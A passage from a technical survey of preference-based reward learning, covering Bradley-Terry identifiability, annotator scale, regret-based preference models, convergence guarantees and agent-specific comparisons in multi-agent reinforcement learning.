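| 8, 6 | 6, 6 | 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

The last row fits everything because it adds 5 to every contribution. A reward model scores single steps, so a constant added to every step cancels when the two segments have equal length. The constant also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if all episodes have the same length, but it can change the ranking if they don't. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world where each step has a reward of -1 until the agent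 reaches a goal. Adding 2 makes each step's reward +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In the paper's grid worlds with episodes of varying length, policies learned from comparisons performed catastrophically badly without a correction for the constant. One correction is to pad finished episodes with steps whose reward is zero by definition, so that the comparisons include a known reward.

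### The scale of each agent's reward

The agent-specific equations hold only if $\beta$ is the same for every agent. The program recovers $\beta$ times each difference, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic noise with a scale of exactly 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows this by deriving the model from a more general one. The fitted reward is therefore in units of the annotator's noise. This is harmless for a single reward, but rewards in different units can't be meaningfully added.

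Suppose one annotator judges agent 1 with $\beta = 1$ and another judges agent 2 with $\beta = 0.5$. In a third trajectory, Z, agent 1 contributes 3 and agent 2 contributes −2, so the team's return is 1, compared with 2 in Y. From Y to Z, agent 1 gains 2 and agent 2 loses 3. In the fitted rewards, the gain is still 2 but the loss is only 1.5, so their sum is higher for Z. The more consistent annotator has more weight in the sum, for reasons unrelated to the task. A single annotator who finds one agent's role easier to judge would cause the same distortion.

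*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) addresses a related problem, where many workers of differing competence compare the same items. Competence acts as $\beta$, so the comparisons don't determine the rewards' overall scale. After each round of fitting, the method rescales the rewards to a standard spread and adjusts the competences to match. This works because all the workers judge the same set of rewards. When each agent has a separate reward, giving those rewards the same spread would only replace one arbitrary weighting with another, since an agent whose behaviour hardly matters would count as much as one whose behaviour decides the outcome.

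Trajectory-level comparisons can determine the correct weights, $a$ and $b$, on the two fitted rewards. With $\beta = 1$ for the trajectory-level annotator, the comparison of X and Y gives $2a = 2$, and the comparison of Z and Y gives $2a - 1.5b = -1$. So $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, which exactly corrects for the second annotator's inconsistency. Trajectory-level answers are therefore useful when consistency varies between annotators, even though they are redundant when all annotators are equally consistent.

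### One reward function for all agents

A designer can narrow these gaps by fitting a single function $f$ that scores every agent from its own observations and actions. Suppose agent 1's behaviour in X is $p$, and agent 2 in X and both agents in Y all show the same behaviour, $q$. The trajectory-level equation becomes

$$[f(p) + f(q)] - 2f(q) = f(p) - f(q) = 2.$$

The swapped contributions no longer fit, because $f(p) = 1$ and $f(q) = 3$ would give X a return of 4 and Y a return of 6. Agent-versus-agent answers now also determine the team's direction, because adding 10 to both agents in Y would add 10 to agent 2 in X and contradict the annotator's answers about X.

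Both arguments hold only if behaviours recur. If one agent always steers while the other always pushes, the program cannot use trajectory-level answers to divide the credit between steering and pushing, whatever function it fits. And if X and Y had no behaviours in common, agent-versus-agent answers would not connect the two trajectories. *ResponseRank* (2025), which learns from the strength of annotators' preferences, states more generally that the Bradley-Terry model can place items on a common scale only if a chain of comparisons links them.

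A shared function also puts all the agents on one scale when they do the same kinds of things. If each agent has its own role, the function can score each role in a different unit, and the scale problem returns. The drawback of sharing is that a behaviour has the same value whichever agent shows it. A more flexible function, such as the boat swarm's reward model, also takes the teammates' trajectories as input, so it can give $q$ one value in X and another in Y. That may be more realistic, but it brings back the gaps.

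### What comparisons leave open for a single learner

A comparison of whole trajectories doesn't show which steps earned the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function would leave each source of data unchanged. Its results assume unlimited data and a known model of the annotator, so they are upper limits on what any algorithm could learn.

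With Bradley-Terry answers about complete trajectories, one undetectable change is *potential shaping*. It adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero in terminal states. A robot might receive a bonus for entering a room and lose it again on leaving. Summed over a trajectory, the additions cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, so comparisons stay the same as long as all starting states have the same $\Phi$. Shaping moves credit between steps but never changes which policies are optimal. The only other ambiguity concerns transitions that the learner can never reach.

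Comparisons of fragments reveal more, and if the annotator compares fragments of every length, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, including the constant. This is because some of the comparisons are between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. Practical systems don't collect such comparisons, and Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on fragment length to future work.

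An annotator who never errs reveals less about the reward than one who errs in the Bradley-Terry pattern. Error-free answers give only the order of the returns, while the rate of errors shows how far apart they are. In an example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that yields $r$ or $-10$ with equal probability. An error-free annotator ranks winning above safety and safety above losing for every positive $r$, but the gamble is the better action only if $r$ exceeds 10. If the true $r$ is 11, a reward model with $r = 9$ fits the answers equally well but leads to the wrong policy. Many simulated annotators are error-free, including the one in Metz and colleagues' baseline experiments. Knox and colleagues also show that error-free answers can fail even when outcomes are deterministic, if the annotator compares only segments of one fixed length.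 Suppose an agent can end the episode with one step that has a reward of $-10$, or with two steps that have a reward of $-4$ each. An annotator who compares single steps prefers a $-4$ step to the $-10$ step. The annotator would still prefer the smaller penalty if it were $-6$ per step, although the two-step route would then total $-12$ and be worse.

Skalse and colleagues show that comparing *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories, solves the problem with the gamble. If the annotator compares the gamble itself with the safe action, their answer changes at $r = 10$. Comparing groups of trajectories, as in the household-robot system described earlier, comes close to this, since a large group from one policy includes both good and bad outcomes. Inferring distances from the annotator's error rate instead is fragile, because the distances are correct only if the errors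 follow the Bradley-Terry pattern.

The paper also shows when combining sources helps. If each of two sources separates some pair of rewards that the other cannot, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. Trajectory-level and agent-versus-agent answers meet this condition, as the second and third rows of the table show. For a single learner in one environment, however, most sources have similar ambiguities, and Skalse and colleagues expect collecting data in several environments to help more.

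A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. If an action leads to two states equally often, rewards of 1 and 1 for reaching them give the same Q-value as rewards of 0 and 2. In a new environment where the action always leads to the second state, it earns 1 under the first pair of rewards and 2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that any source whose answers depend only on Q-values leaves the expected reward unconstrained wherever the new environment's transitions differ. This applies to demonstrations, and to comparisons of single actions if the annotator judges them by what follows. Comparisons based on the rewards within a trajectory avoid the problem, except for transitions that cannot occur during training.

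### Comparisons against demonstrations and corrections

Larian, Lin and colleagues ranked comparisons against other kinds of feedback in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026). Their reward is linear, $w^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists known features of a step and $w$ holds the unknown weights. As in the household-robot system, each error-free answer rules out the weights that contradict it. Those weights lie on one side of a plane through the space of weights, and the volume left after all the answers measures the remaining ambiguity.

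Unlimited comparisons provably leave a strictly smaller volume of possible reward functions than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. The proof treats each of these other types of feedback as a restricted comparison. A demonstration is preferred to every alternative from the same starting state, but it doesn't rank two poor trajectories against each other. A correction is preferred to the trajectory it corrects, which has the same starting state. An emergency stop means that halting is preferred to continuing. An annotator who can compare any two trajectories can make all of these comparisons and others.

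The result therefore nearly follows from the definitions. The word "strictly" also requires the assumption that at least one comparison adds something the other feedback does not imply. For corrections, this requires at least two starting states. Allowing comparisons between any two trajectories is also optimistic, since people may find it hard to compare episodes that began in different situations.

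Uncertain outcomes further weaken the claim about demonstrations. In the gamble above, an expert who takes the risk reveals that $r$ is at least 10, which no number of error-free comparisons between outcomes could show. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a demonstrated trajectory has at least as high a return as every alternative from the same start, which is false when an expert gambles and loses.

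The ranking changes when there are few queries, even in Larian and colleagues' own grid world, where outcomes are certain. Five demonstrations left a smaller volume than five comparisons, because each demonstration stands for many comparisons. It took 15 to 20 comparisons to reach a similar volume. Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave weights undetermined. If all trajectories there have the same value for some feature, no answer depends on that feature's weight, and only another environment can reveal it.

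### Preferences that no summed reward can express

All these results assume that the annotator judges a trajectory by adding up the rewards of its steps. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) identifies conditions on preferences over trajectories under which such a reward function exists. The weaker condition that preferences over the future don't depend on the past is not enough, because it allows each step to multiply all later rewards by some factor as well as add its own reward.

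People may also be unable to rank some pairs, such as a fast, risky drive and a slow, safe one. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) therefore treats preferences as a partial order, in which some trajectories are incomparable. Representing such an order requires a utility with several components, for example one for speed and one for safety. Finding the smallest number of components is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Drago and colleagues give an efficient way to approximate a utility with step-by-step rewards and bound how much worse the resulting policy can be. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) models four possible answers to a comparison: a preference for either trajectory, "equally good" and "incomparable". Labeling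 both of the last two as 0.5 loses the distinction between them, and collecting more data labeled this way cannot recover it.

Annotators' choices can show that no single reward fits them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that annotators who pay different amounts of attention to different pairs will generally violate this rule. But some biases are consistent with it. If inattentive annotators default to the shorter answer, a reward for brevity can fit their choices perfectly, and the program cannot distinguish this bias from a real preference.

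The type of question also matters when annotators disagree. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise question then splits the population evenly. The same happens if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, even though half the people now rank B first and nobody did before. If each person answers only one pairwise question, the program cannot distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying such groups requires rankings of at least three responses.

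### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

Knox and colleagues' main objection in 2022 was that people judge how well the agent acted, which is not the same as how much reward it collected. In the grid world where each step costs 1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both return −2. The standard model predicts an even split between them, but most people would surely prefer the steps towards the goal. The authors propose that preferences depend on *regret*,

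$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from acting optimally in state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the Q-value from before. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. Each step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it, so the two have a regret of 4. The annotator prefers the segment with the lower regret, with a probability that is again logistic in the difference.

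Unlimited comparisons based on regret provably always identify a reward with the right optimal policies. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state. This holds even when the annotator makes no errors or episodes vary in length, cases where comparisons based on summed reward can fail. In the gamble, the annotator prefers the better decision, whatever its outcome.

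*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that if people judge regret, the usual loss recovers the *optimal advantage*, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is the negative of each step's regret. Using it as a reward still preserves the optimal policies, because the best action in every state scores 0 and the others score less. It may even make learning easier, because the advantage already takes future rewards into account.

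Using the fitted advantage function as a reward can fail because of errors in the fit. If the best action scores slightly above 0 in some states, a policy may find a loop with a positive total and repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the policy tries to end the episode, even when it should continue. In a comparison between training on the fitted function as a reward and choosing its highest-scoring action in each state, performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. This explanation correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75. Padding finished episodes with zero-reward steps reduced the bias toward looping or ending early but did not remove it. Skalse and colleagues' result on new environments also applies to the advantage, because it is derived from Q-values.

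Regret would also change the meaning of questions about teams. If two agents both act optimally, each has zero regret, even if one scored every goal and the other had nothing to do. An annotator judging their decisions would rate them equal, but the likelihood for agent-versus-agent comparisons favors the scorer. Asking who "contributed more" instead of who "played better" might avoid this mismatch.

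The regret model also assumes a lot about what annotators know. *SP3O* (2026) objects that they would need to understand how the environment responds to every action to estimate $V^*$ and $Q^*$. Its own model lies between summed reward and regret, including a form of Q-value to account for the future but assuming less knowledge from the annotator. Knox and colleagues concede that regret requires people to recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible where they lack expertise, and that people may sometimes favour a lucky outcome over a good decision.

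Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, respond to this dispute by trying to change the annotators' answers instead of the model. They train people to judge by a chosen standard, or reword the question to suggest it. They also distinguish regret from a third standard, the change in expected return, which counts how things turned out as well as how well the agent chose. The two standards agree when each action has only one possible outcome, but a driver who takes a sensible risk and crashes does well by regret and badly by the change in expected return. If wording can change which standard people use, the wording of a question is part of its type, and two systems that both ask "which is better?" may be learning different things.

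## What proofs say about convergence and local optima

The results on identifiability assume an annotator who answers every possible question infinitely often. A real learner gets a limited number of answers, and only about behaviour its own policy has produced. Several groups have proved how close to the best policy such a learner can get, and how many comparisons it needs.

"Convergence" can mean three things in these proofs. The reward model converges if its error shrinks as answers accumulate. The policy converges if training on a fixed reward model settles on a policy that scores well under that model. The online loop converges if the policy approaches the best one under the true reward while the program keeps collecting comparisons and refitting the model. Users care about the loop. It can fail even when the reward model and the policy both converge, because the reward model may be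 accurate about everything the annotator has compared and still be wrong about the best behaviour.

### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that this happens with fixed datasets. In their setting, annotators compare responses to prompts, and the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights $\theta^*$. After $n$ comparisons, the usual Bradley-Terry fit $\hat\theta$ satisfies

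$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences, taken over the pairs that annotators compared. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, so the reward model converges.

For any $n$ above 1, there are still problems where a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. Suppose annotators compare response A with response B $n-1$ times, and with response C only once. A is the best response, and its true reward is 1 higher than C's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C wins its only comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the fit places C as far above A as the allowed range permits, and the policy picks C.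 The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27 however large $n$ is. The average error still shrinks as $n$ grows, because only one comparison in $n$ involves C.

Zhu and colleagues remedy this with *pessimism*, which lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data barely cover. C would get a large penalty because it appears only once. If the data cover the best response well enough, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks at the same $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate as the error in the reward model. A similar result holds for comparisons of whole trajectories.

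OpenAI's language model InstructGPT learned from rankings of $K$ responses, which the training program split into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Zhu and colleagues compared this method with fitting the full Plackett-Luce likelihood. Both estimates converge to the correct reward at the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate, and both lead to near-optimal policies when combined with pessimism. When there are many rankings, the full-likelihood estimate has a smaller variance, so it needs fewer of them for the same accuracy.

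Online training makes underrating the best response more dangerous than overrating a worse one. When the reward model overrates a response, the policy starts producing it, and new comparisons correct the error. But the policy may never produce the best response if the model underrates it, so that error can persist. An online learner therefore needs *optimism*, which means favouring behaviour that could still turn out to be the best.

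### Choosing comparisons that reduce uncertainty

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) gave one of the first guarantees for a complete online loop. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks two policies and runs each for one trajectory of $H$ steps, and the annotator says which trajectory is better. The annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a score $s(\tau) = \langle w^*, \phi(\tau) \rangle$, where $\phi$ gives $d$ known features of the whole trajectory and $w^*$ holds their unknown weights. This score need not be a sum of step rewards, so the best policy may depend on the entire episode so far.

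Write $s(\pi)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ for the best policy. The learner's *regret* is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ s(\pi^*) - \frac{s(\pi_t^1) + s(\pi_t^2)}{2} \right].$$

This is the total loss from running worse policies during training. It is a different quantity from the regret by which Knox and colleagues' annotators may judge a segment. If the learner knows the environment's transition probabilities, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

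$$R_T \le (4\kappa\, b_T + 2 a_T) \sqrt{2dT \log\left(1 + \frac{TB}{\kappa d}\right)}.$$

$B$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector $\phi(\tau)$. The terms $a_T$ and $b_T$ also depend on $W$, the limit on the length of $w^*$, and on $\delta$. Apart from logarithms, they grow no faster than $\sqrt{d}$, so the regret grows as $d\sqrt{T}$ and the average loss per round shrinks as $d/\sqrt{T}$. The number of states doesn't matter. (The abstract gives the bound with a factor $S$, but this seems to be another name for $W$.)

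The constant $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of a preference. It is about 9.5 if scores can reach 2 in size, but about 22,000 if they can reach 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest when annotators hardly ever err, which is also when their answers provide the least information about how far apart the scores are.

To explore, the learner keeps a set of all policies that could still be the best, given the answers so far and their uncertainty. With high probability, the best policy always stays in this set. The learner then compares the two policies in the set whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier comparisons have measured poorly. Since both are plausible candidates, trying them sacrifices little performance, and the answer rules out other policies.

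A learner that knows the transition probabilities can calculate what features a policy would produce without running it. Knowing them is realistic for a language model, where the next state is the old text plus a new token, but not for most robots. Pacchiano and colleagues also cover unknown transitions, with an algorithm that gives extra weight to policies that visit unfamiliar states and actions. Its regret still grows as $\sqrt{T}$ but also depends on the number of states and actions. Both bounds are stated in terms of the number of comparisons, not computing time. The learner has to search over policies that depend on the full history, and the number of these policies grows faster than exponentially.

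### The cost of judging whole trajectories

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to large state spaces with unknown transitions and rewards that need not be linear. They assume instead that the learner's function classes are rich enough to represent the true reward and Q-values, along with the targets that arise when Q-values are updated. Their first result is for a learner that receives one number at the end of each episode. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best return, it needs roughly

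$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $d$ measures the complexity of the function classes. The *coverability* $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how varied the policies' behaviour can be. If it is 10, some fixed distribution over states and actions gives every state-action pair at least a tenth of the probability that any policy gives it.

Replacing the number with a preference between two trajectories changes only a constant in the formula. This constant includes the factor $4e^{2\beta}/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the annotator's reliability and returns lie between 0 and 1. The factor is about 30 at $\beta = 1$, 490 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 3,500 at $\beta = 5$. The guarantee is therefore weaker when annotators are either very noisy or nearly error-free.

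The algorithm solves the credit assignment problem by mixing policies. For every $h$ from 1 to $H$, it follows the new policy for the first $h$ steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. An annotator then compares the resulting trajectory with one from the reference policy alone. Switching after step 4 and switching after step 5 differ only in which policy chooses the fifth action, so comparing the two results isolates the value of that choice.

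When coverability is modest, trajectory-level feedback costs only about a factor of $H$ more episodes than rewards for every step. But Chen and colleagues also prove that the gap can be exponential. Their example has two steps and a hidden direction $v$ in $d$-dimensional space. The learner picks a direction $a$ from a large finite set that includes $v$, and gets the average rewards

$$r_1 = \tfrac13\left[1 + \langle a, v\rangle + \max\!\left(0, \langle a, v\rangle - \tfrac23\right)\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\left[1 - \langle a, v\rangle\right].$$

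The inner product $\langle a, v\rangle$ is 1 if $a = v$ and at most 2/3 for every other choice. With feedback on each step, $r_2$ shows how close $a$ is to $v$, and the learner needs about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. In the sum of the two rewards, the closeness terms cancel, so every wrong direction has an average return of 2/3 and only $v$ has 7/9. A learner that sees only this sum can do no better than try the directions one by one. For $d = 100$, the construction allows more than 600 million directions.

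The proof covers numerical outcomes, but whole-trajectory comparisons fail in the same way. Any two wrong choices have the same expected return, so a Bradley-Terry annotator would choose between them at random. An annotator who compared only the second steps would favour the direction further from $v$, which is just as useful as a hint. The example is artificial because the rewards cancel exactly and the coverability is exponential in $d$, but it shows that asking a finer-grained question can make an almost impossible problem easy.

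### How a loop gets stuck

Chen and colleagues' algorithm departs from the standard loop by fitting the reward and the Q-values together. Among the combinations that agree with the feedback, it favours those that promise the highest return. This matters because fitting the reward first can leave the loop stuck forever. Their example has two steps, and the learner's action matters only in the second. The reward model can choose between two reward functions:

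| Reward function | First step | Action 1 in second step | Action 2 in second step | Return with action 1 | Return with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the policy has only taken action 2, every trajectory has returned 0.39 and both functions fit the data perfectly. If the program picks the wrong function, action 2 looks better, so the policy takes it again and the new data still fit both functions. The reward model makes no errors on its data and the policy is optimal for the reward model, but the loop loses 0.01 in every episode. Comparisons would not help, because all the trajectories have equal returns under either function.

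Chen and colleagues show that the loop stays stuck even if the planning algorithm is optimistic about Q-values, because the fitted reward has already excluded the better possibility. Joint fitting avoids this because the predicted value is 0.40 under the true reward and at most 0.39 under the wrong one, so the learner tries action 1 and finds out which reward is right.

Occasional random actions would also break this loop, because the policy would sometimes take action 1, and the return of 0.40 would rule out the wrong reward. Practical systems rely on such randomness, or on novelty rewards like PEBBLE's, but neither has a guarantee like Chen and colleagues'. Random actions work here because a single different action is enough. If the best behaviour required 20 particular actions in a row, with four options each time, a policy acting at random would find it about once in a trillion episodes.

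### Agent-specific comparisons and Nash equilibria

Teams can get stuck in another way, because improving may require several agents to change at once. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, present the most detailed theory of agent-specific comparisons so far. In their method, MAGPIE, each agent has its own annotator, who judges only that agent. Their first theorem concerns an idealised algorithm:

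1. Start with any joint policy.
2. Take one agent and try each of its alternative policies, leaving its teammates' policies unchanged.
3. Show the agent's annotator a segment from the old joint policy and one from the new.
4. If the annotator prefers the new segment, the agent switches.
5. Continue through all the agents until none of them switches.

Theorem 1 states that the algorithm ends at a Nash equilibrium if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the segments are long enough. The proof relies on the assumption that an agent's annotator prefers the new segment exactly when the change raises the team's expected return. Every switch therefore raises that return, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier joint policy. Since there are finitely many joint policies, it must stop. It stops only when no agent can raise the team's expected return alone, which is the definition of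 a Nash equilibrium.

This proof relies mostly on the assumption, which makes the answer about one agent identical to the answer about the team, so a single annotator making trajectory-level comparisons of the same segments would give the same result. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect agent-specific questions to work better, although they may well be easier to answer. The assumption also requires the annotator to rank joint policies by their average returns after seeing only one segment from each, even though a segment's return can differ from the average by chance.

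Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical and present it as a conceptual framework. An agent with 10 states and four actions has about a million deterministic policies to try. The theorem also requires infinitely long segments, unless any two segments differ in return by some minimum amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 per step and a minimum difference of 1, the required length is 528 steps, while the segments in MAGPIE's experiments are 3 to 20 steps long.

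To explain why annotators might agree with the team's return, the paper assumes that each annotator judges by a local reward for their agent. According to a lemma, agreement then follows if the team's reward increases with every local reward. But changing one agent's behaviour can also affect its teammates' rewards. In the earlier example, going from trajectory Y to trajectory Z raised agent 1's contribution by 2 and lowered agent 2's by 3. An annotator who looked only at agent 1 would approve this change, even though it lowered the team's return by 1. The paper excludes such cases by also assuming that an agent's gain is always larger than its teammates' total loss. MAGPIE encourages this with an extra loss term that penalises reward models when an agent's preferred segment has a lower predicted return for the team.

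### From an ideal algorithm to fitted rewards

The practical version of MAGPIE fits a reward model for each agent and trains the team on the sum of the models' outputs. According to Theorem 2, if the reward models match the annotators' preferences perfectly, any joint policy that maximises this sum is a Nash equilibrium under the true team reward. In the proof, if some agent could raise the true return by changing only its own policy, its annotator would prefer the change and its local return would rise. Its teammates would lose less than it gained, so the sum would rise, contradicting the assumption that the original policy maximised it.

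Theorem 4 allows for errors in the reward models. Suppose that each model's output is within $\epsilon_r$ of $\alpha r^i + c$ for every state and joint action, where $r^i$ is agent $i$'s true local reward. Then for a team of $n$ agents with discount factor $\gamma$, a Nash equilibrium under the fitted rewards is an approximate one under the true local rewards. No agent acting alone can raise their discounted sum, measured on the same scale, by more than

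$$\epsilon = \frac{2n\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}.$$

The errors of $n$ models can add up to $n\epsilon_r$ per step. Summing over all future steps divides this by $1-\gamma$. The factor of 2 appears because the fitted rewards can be too high for the current policy and too low for the alternative at the same time. With five agents, $\epsilon_r = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 10. If each agent can earn at most 1 per step, the largest possible team return is 500, so a gain of 10 is fairly small.

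The theorem uses the same $\alpha$ for every agent, although separate annotators may give each reward model its own scale. It also measures the possible gain in summed local rewards, which may differ from the team's actual objective. Mu and colleagues cite their Theorem 3 for the claim that $\epsilon_r$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ comparisons, but the claim does not follow from it. Theorem 3 bounds the average squared error by a term that shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the guaranteed error shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four. An average can also hide large errors in rare situations, while Theorem 4 needs a bound that holds everywhere.

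### A team that never finds the better equilibrium

The theorems guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, although Mu and colleagues write that aligned preferences will drive the team "toward globally optimal joint policies". For example, in a game where two agents each choose A or B, the team might get 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. Both-A and both-B are Nash equilibria, because an agent that switches alone reduces the team's payoff to 0, but only both-A is globally optimal.

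Suppose the ideal algorithm starts at both-B. Each agent's annotator compares the current return of 5 with the return of 0 that would follow if that agent switched alone, and rejects the change. The algorithm therefore stops at half the possible return. If it starts from a mismatch and agent 1 moves first, agent 1 copies agent 2, so the team's final return depends on agent 2's starting action.

A trajectory-level comparison of both-A and both-B would show that both-A is better, since a Bradley-Terry annotator with $\beta = 1$ would pick it 99.3% of the time. But this comparison is possible only if the policies have produced both-A. If each agent independently tries A in 5% of episodes, both try it in one episode out of 400, and there are 38 mismatches for every success.

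Even with a perfect reward model, training may lead agents to a worse equilibrium. Suppose two agents each receive 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If agent 2 chooses A with probability $q$, agent 1's expected return is $10q$ from A and $5(1-q)$ from B, so A is better only when $q$ is above one third. If both agents choose A less often than that, training each on its own expected return makes A rarer still. The better equilibrium then disappears from the data, although the reward model scores it correctly.

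An agent-specific comparison could also reveal the better equilibrium if the annotator saw agent 1's behaviour in both-A and in both-B. The ideal algorithm never shows this pair, because it changes only one agent at a time. Agent-versus-agent comparisons may not reveal the better equilibrium even when the data include both outcomes. If the agents contribute equally in each outcome, the annotator will report no preference between them both times.

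Theorem 2 concerns joint policies that maximise the summed reward, and these need not be stuck at a local optimum. If the summed reward equals the true payoffs, it is maximised when both agents choose A. However, training may not find this policy. MAGPIE uses QMIX, an algorithm that learns separate action values for each agent and combines them so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. If agent 1's value is higher for A than for B, the team's value must be at least as high for A as for B, whatever agent 2 does. In this game, each agent does better by matching the other's action, so QMIX can only approximate the payoffs.

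The maximiser can also be the worse equilibrium if the agents' rewards have different scales. Suppose agents 1 and 2 contribute 2 and 8 in both-A, for a total of 10, and 4 and 1 in both-B, for a total of 5. If agent 1's annotator has $\beta = 4$ and agent 2's has $\beta = 1$, the fitted rewards sum to 16 for both-A and 17 for both-B. Theorem 2 still holds, because both-B is a Nash equilibrium.

### Comparisons limited to an agent's neighbourhood

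In large teams, no annotator can watch every agent, but an annotator who watches only one may miss its effects on others. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a compromise for agents that form a network, like traffic lights at connected junctions. Each agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' current states. For each agent, annotators compare two $H$-step clips that show only the agents within $k$ links of it, and judge the combined reward of that neighbourhood.

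The algorithm has no reward model. In each round, every agent adds a small random change to its policy's parameters. The team runs both the old and the changed joint policy, and several annotators compare the resulting clips for each neighbourhood. The algorithm converts the share of annotators who prefer the new clip into a difference in returns by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula, so 88% becomes 2. Each agent then moves its parameters along its own random change in proportion to this difference, or in the opposite direction if the difference is negative. All the agents change at once, so a single comparison mixes their effects. But the changes are independent, so the teammates' effects average out over many rounds.

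MAGPIE assumes that local judgements agree with the team's return, while Dai and colleagues derive approximate agreement from the structure of the network. An agent's influence travels one link per step, so it takes more than $k$ steps to reach anyone outside the neighbourhood, and by then discounting has reduced its importance. The gradient for the neighbourhood's $H$-step return therefore differs from the gradient for the whole team's return by at most

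$$\frac{G\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \left[ (H+1)\gamma^H + 2\gamma^{k+1} \right],$$

where $r_{\max}$ limits the reward per step and $G$ limits how strongly an agent's log-probabilities respond to its parameters. The error shrinks exponentially as the neighbourhood and the clips grow.

But the bound is loose for moderate values. The fraction in front of the brackets is an upper limit on the size of the true gradient, so the bound is informative only when the bracketed sum is well below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second term alone stays above 1 until the neighbourhood extends to six links, which might cover a whole small network. The actual error could be much smaller than the bound.

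Dai and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches an *$\epsilon$-stationary point*, where the gradient of the team's return is at most $\epsilon$ in size, with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. The guarantee covers the whole online loop, but it is weak. In the coordination game, the gradient is zero when each agent chooses A with probability one third, but the team earns only 3.33 on average there. The gradient also approaches zero as both agents become certain to choose B.

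The proof also assumes that every policy visits every combination of state and action with at least some minimum probability. Dai and colleagues consider this common for policies that give every action some probability. But those probabilities can get arbitrarily close to zero during training, so the assumption requires a limit on how certain the policies become. Even with such a limit, trying both-A occasionally does not make the gradient point towards it.

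The method may also need a lot of feedback. A reliable percentage requires several annotators for each pair of clips, while most systems use one. The preference model divides each neighbourhood's return by the number of agents in the whole network. With 100 agents, a difference of 2 in return becomes 0.02, and annotators who followed the model would pick the better clip only 50.5% of the time. The bound on the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the square of the total number of policy parameters. Dai and colleagues suggest that a trained preference model could replace the human annotators. This would remove the human labour from each query but bring back the risk that the model is wrong about behaviour it has not seen.

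## Simulated-annotator experiments with a single learner

Most algorithms with theoretical guarantees are too slow to run on a walking robot, and little has been proven about the methods people do run. To find out which questions help in practice, researchers usually replace the human annotator with a program and measure how well the policy performs after a given number of answers.

### The usual design

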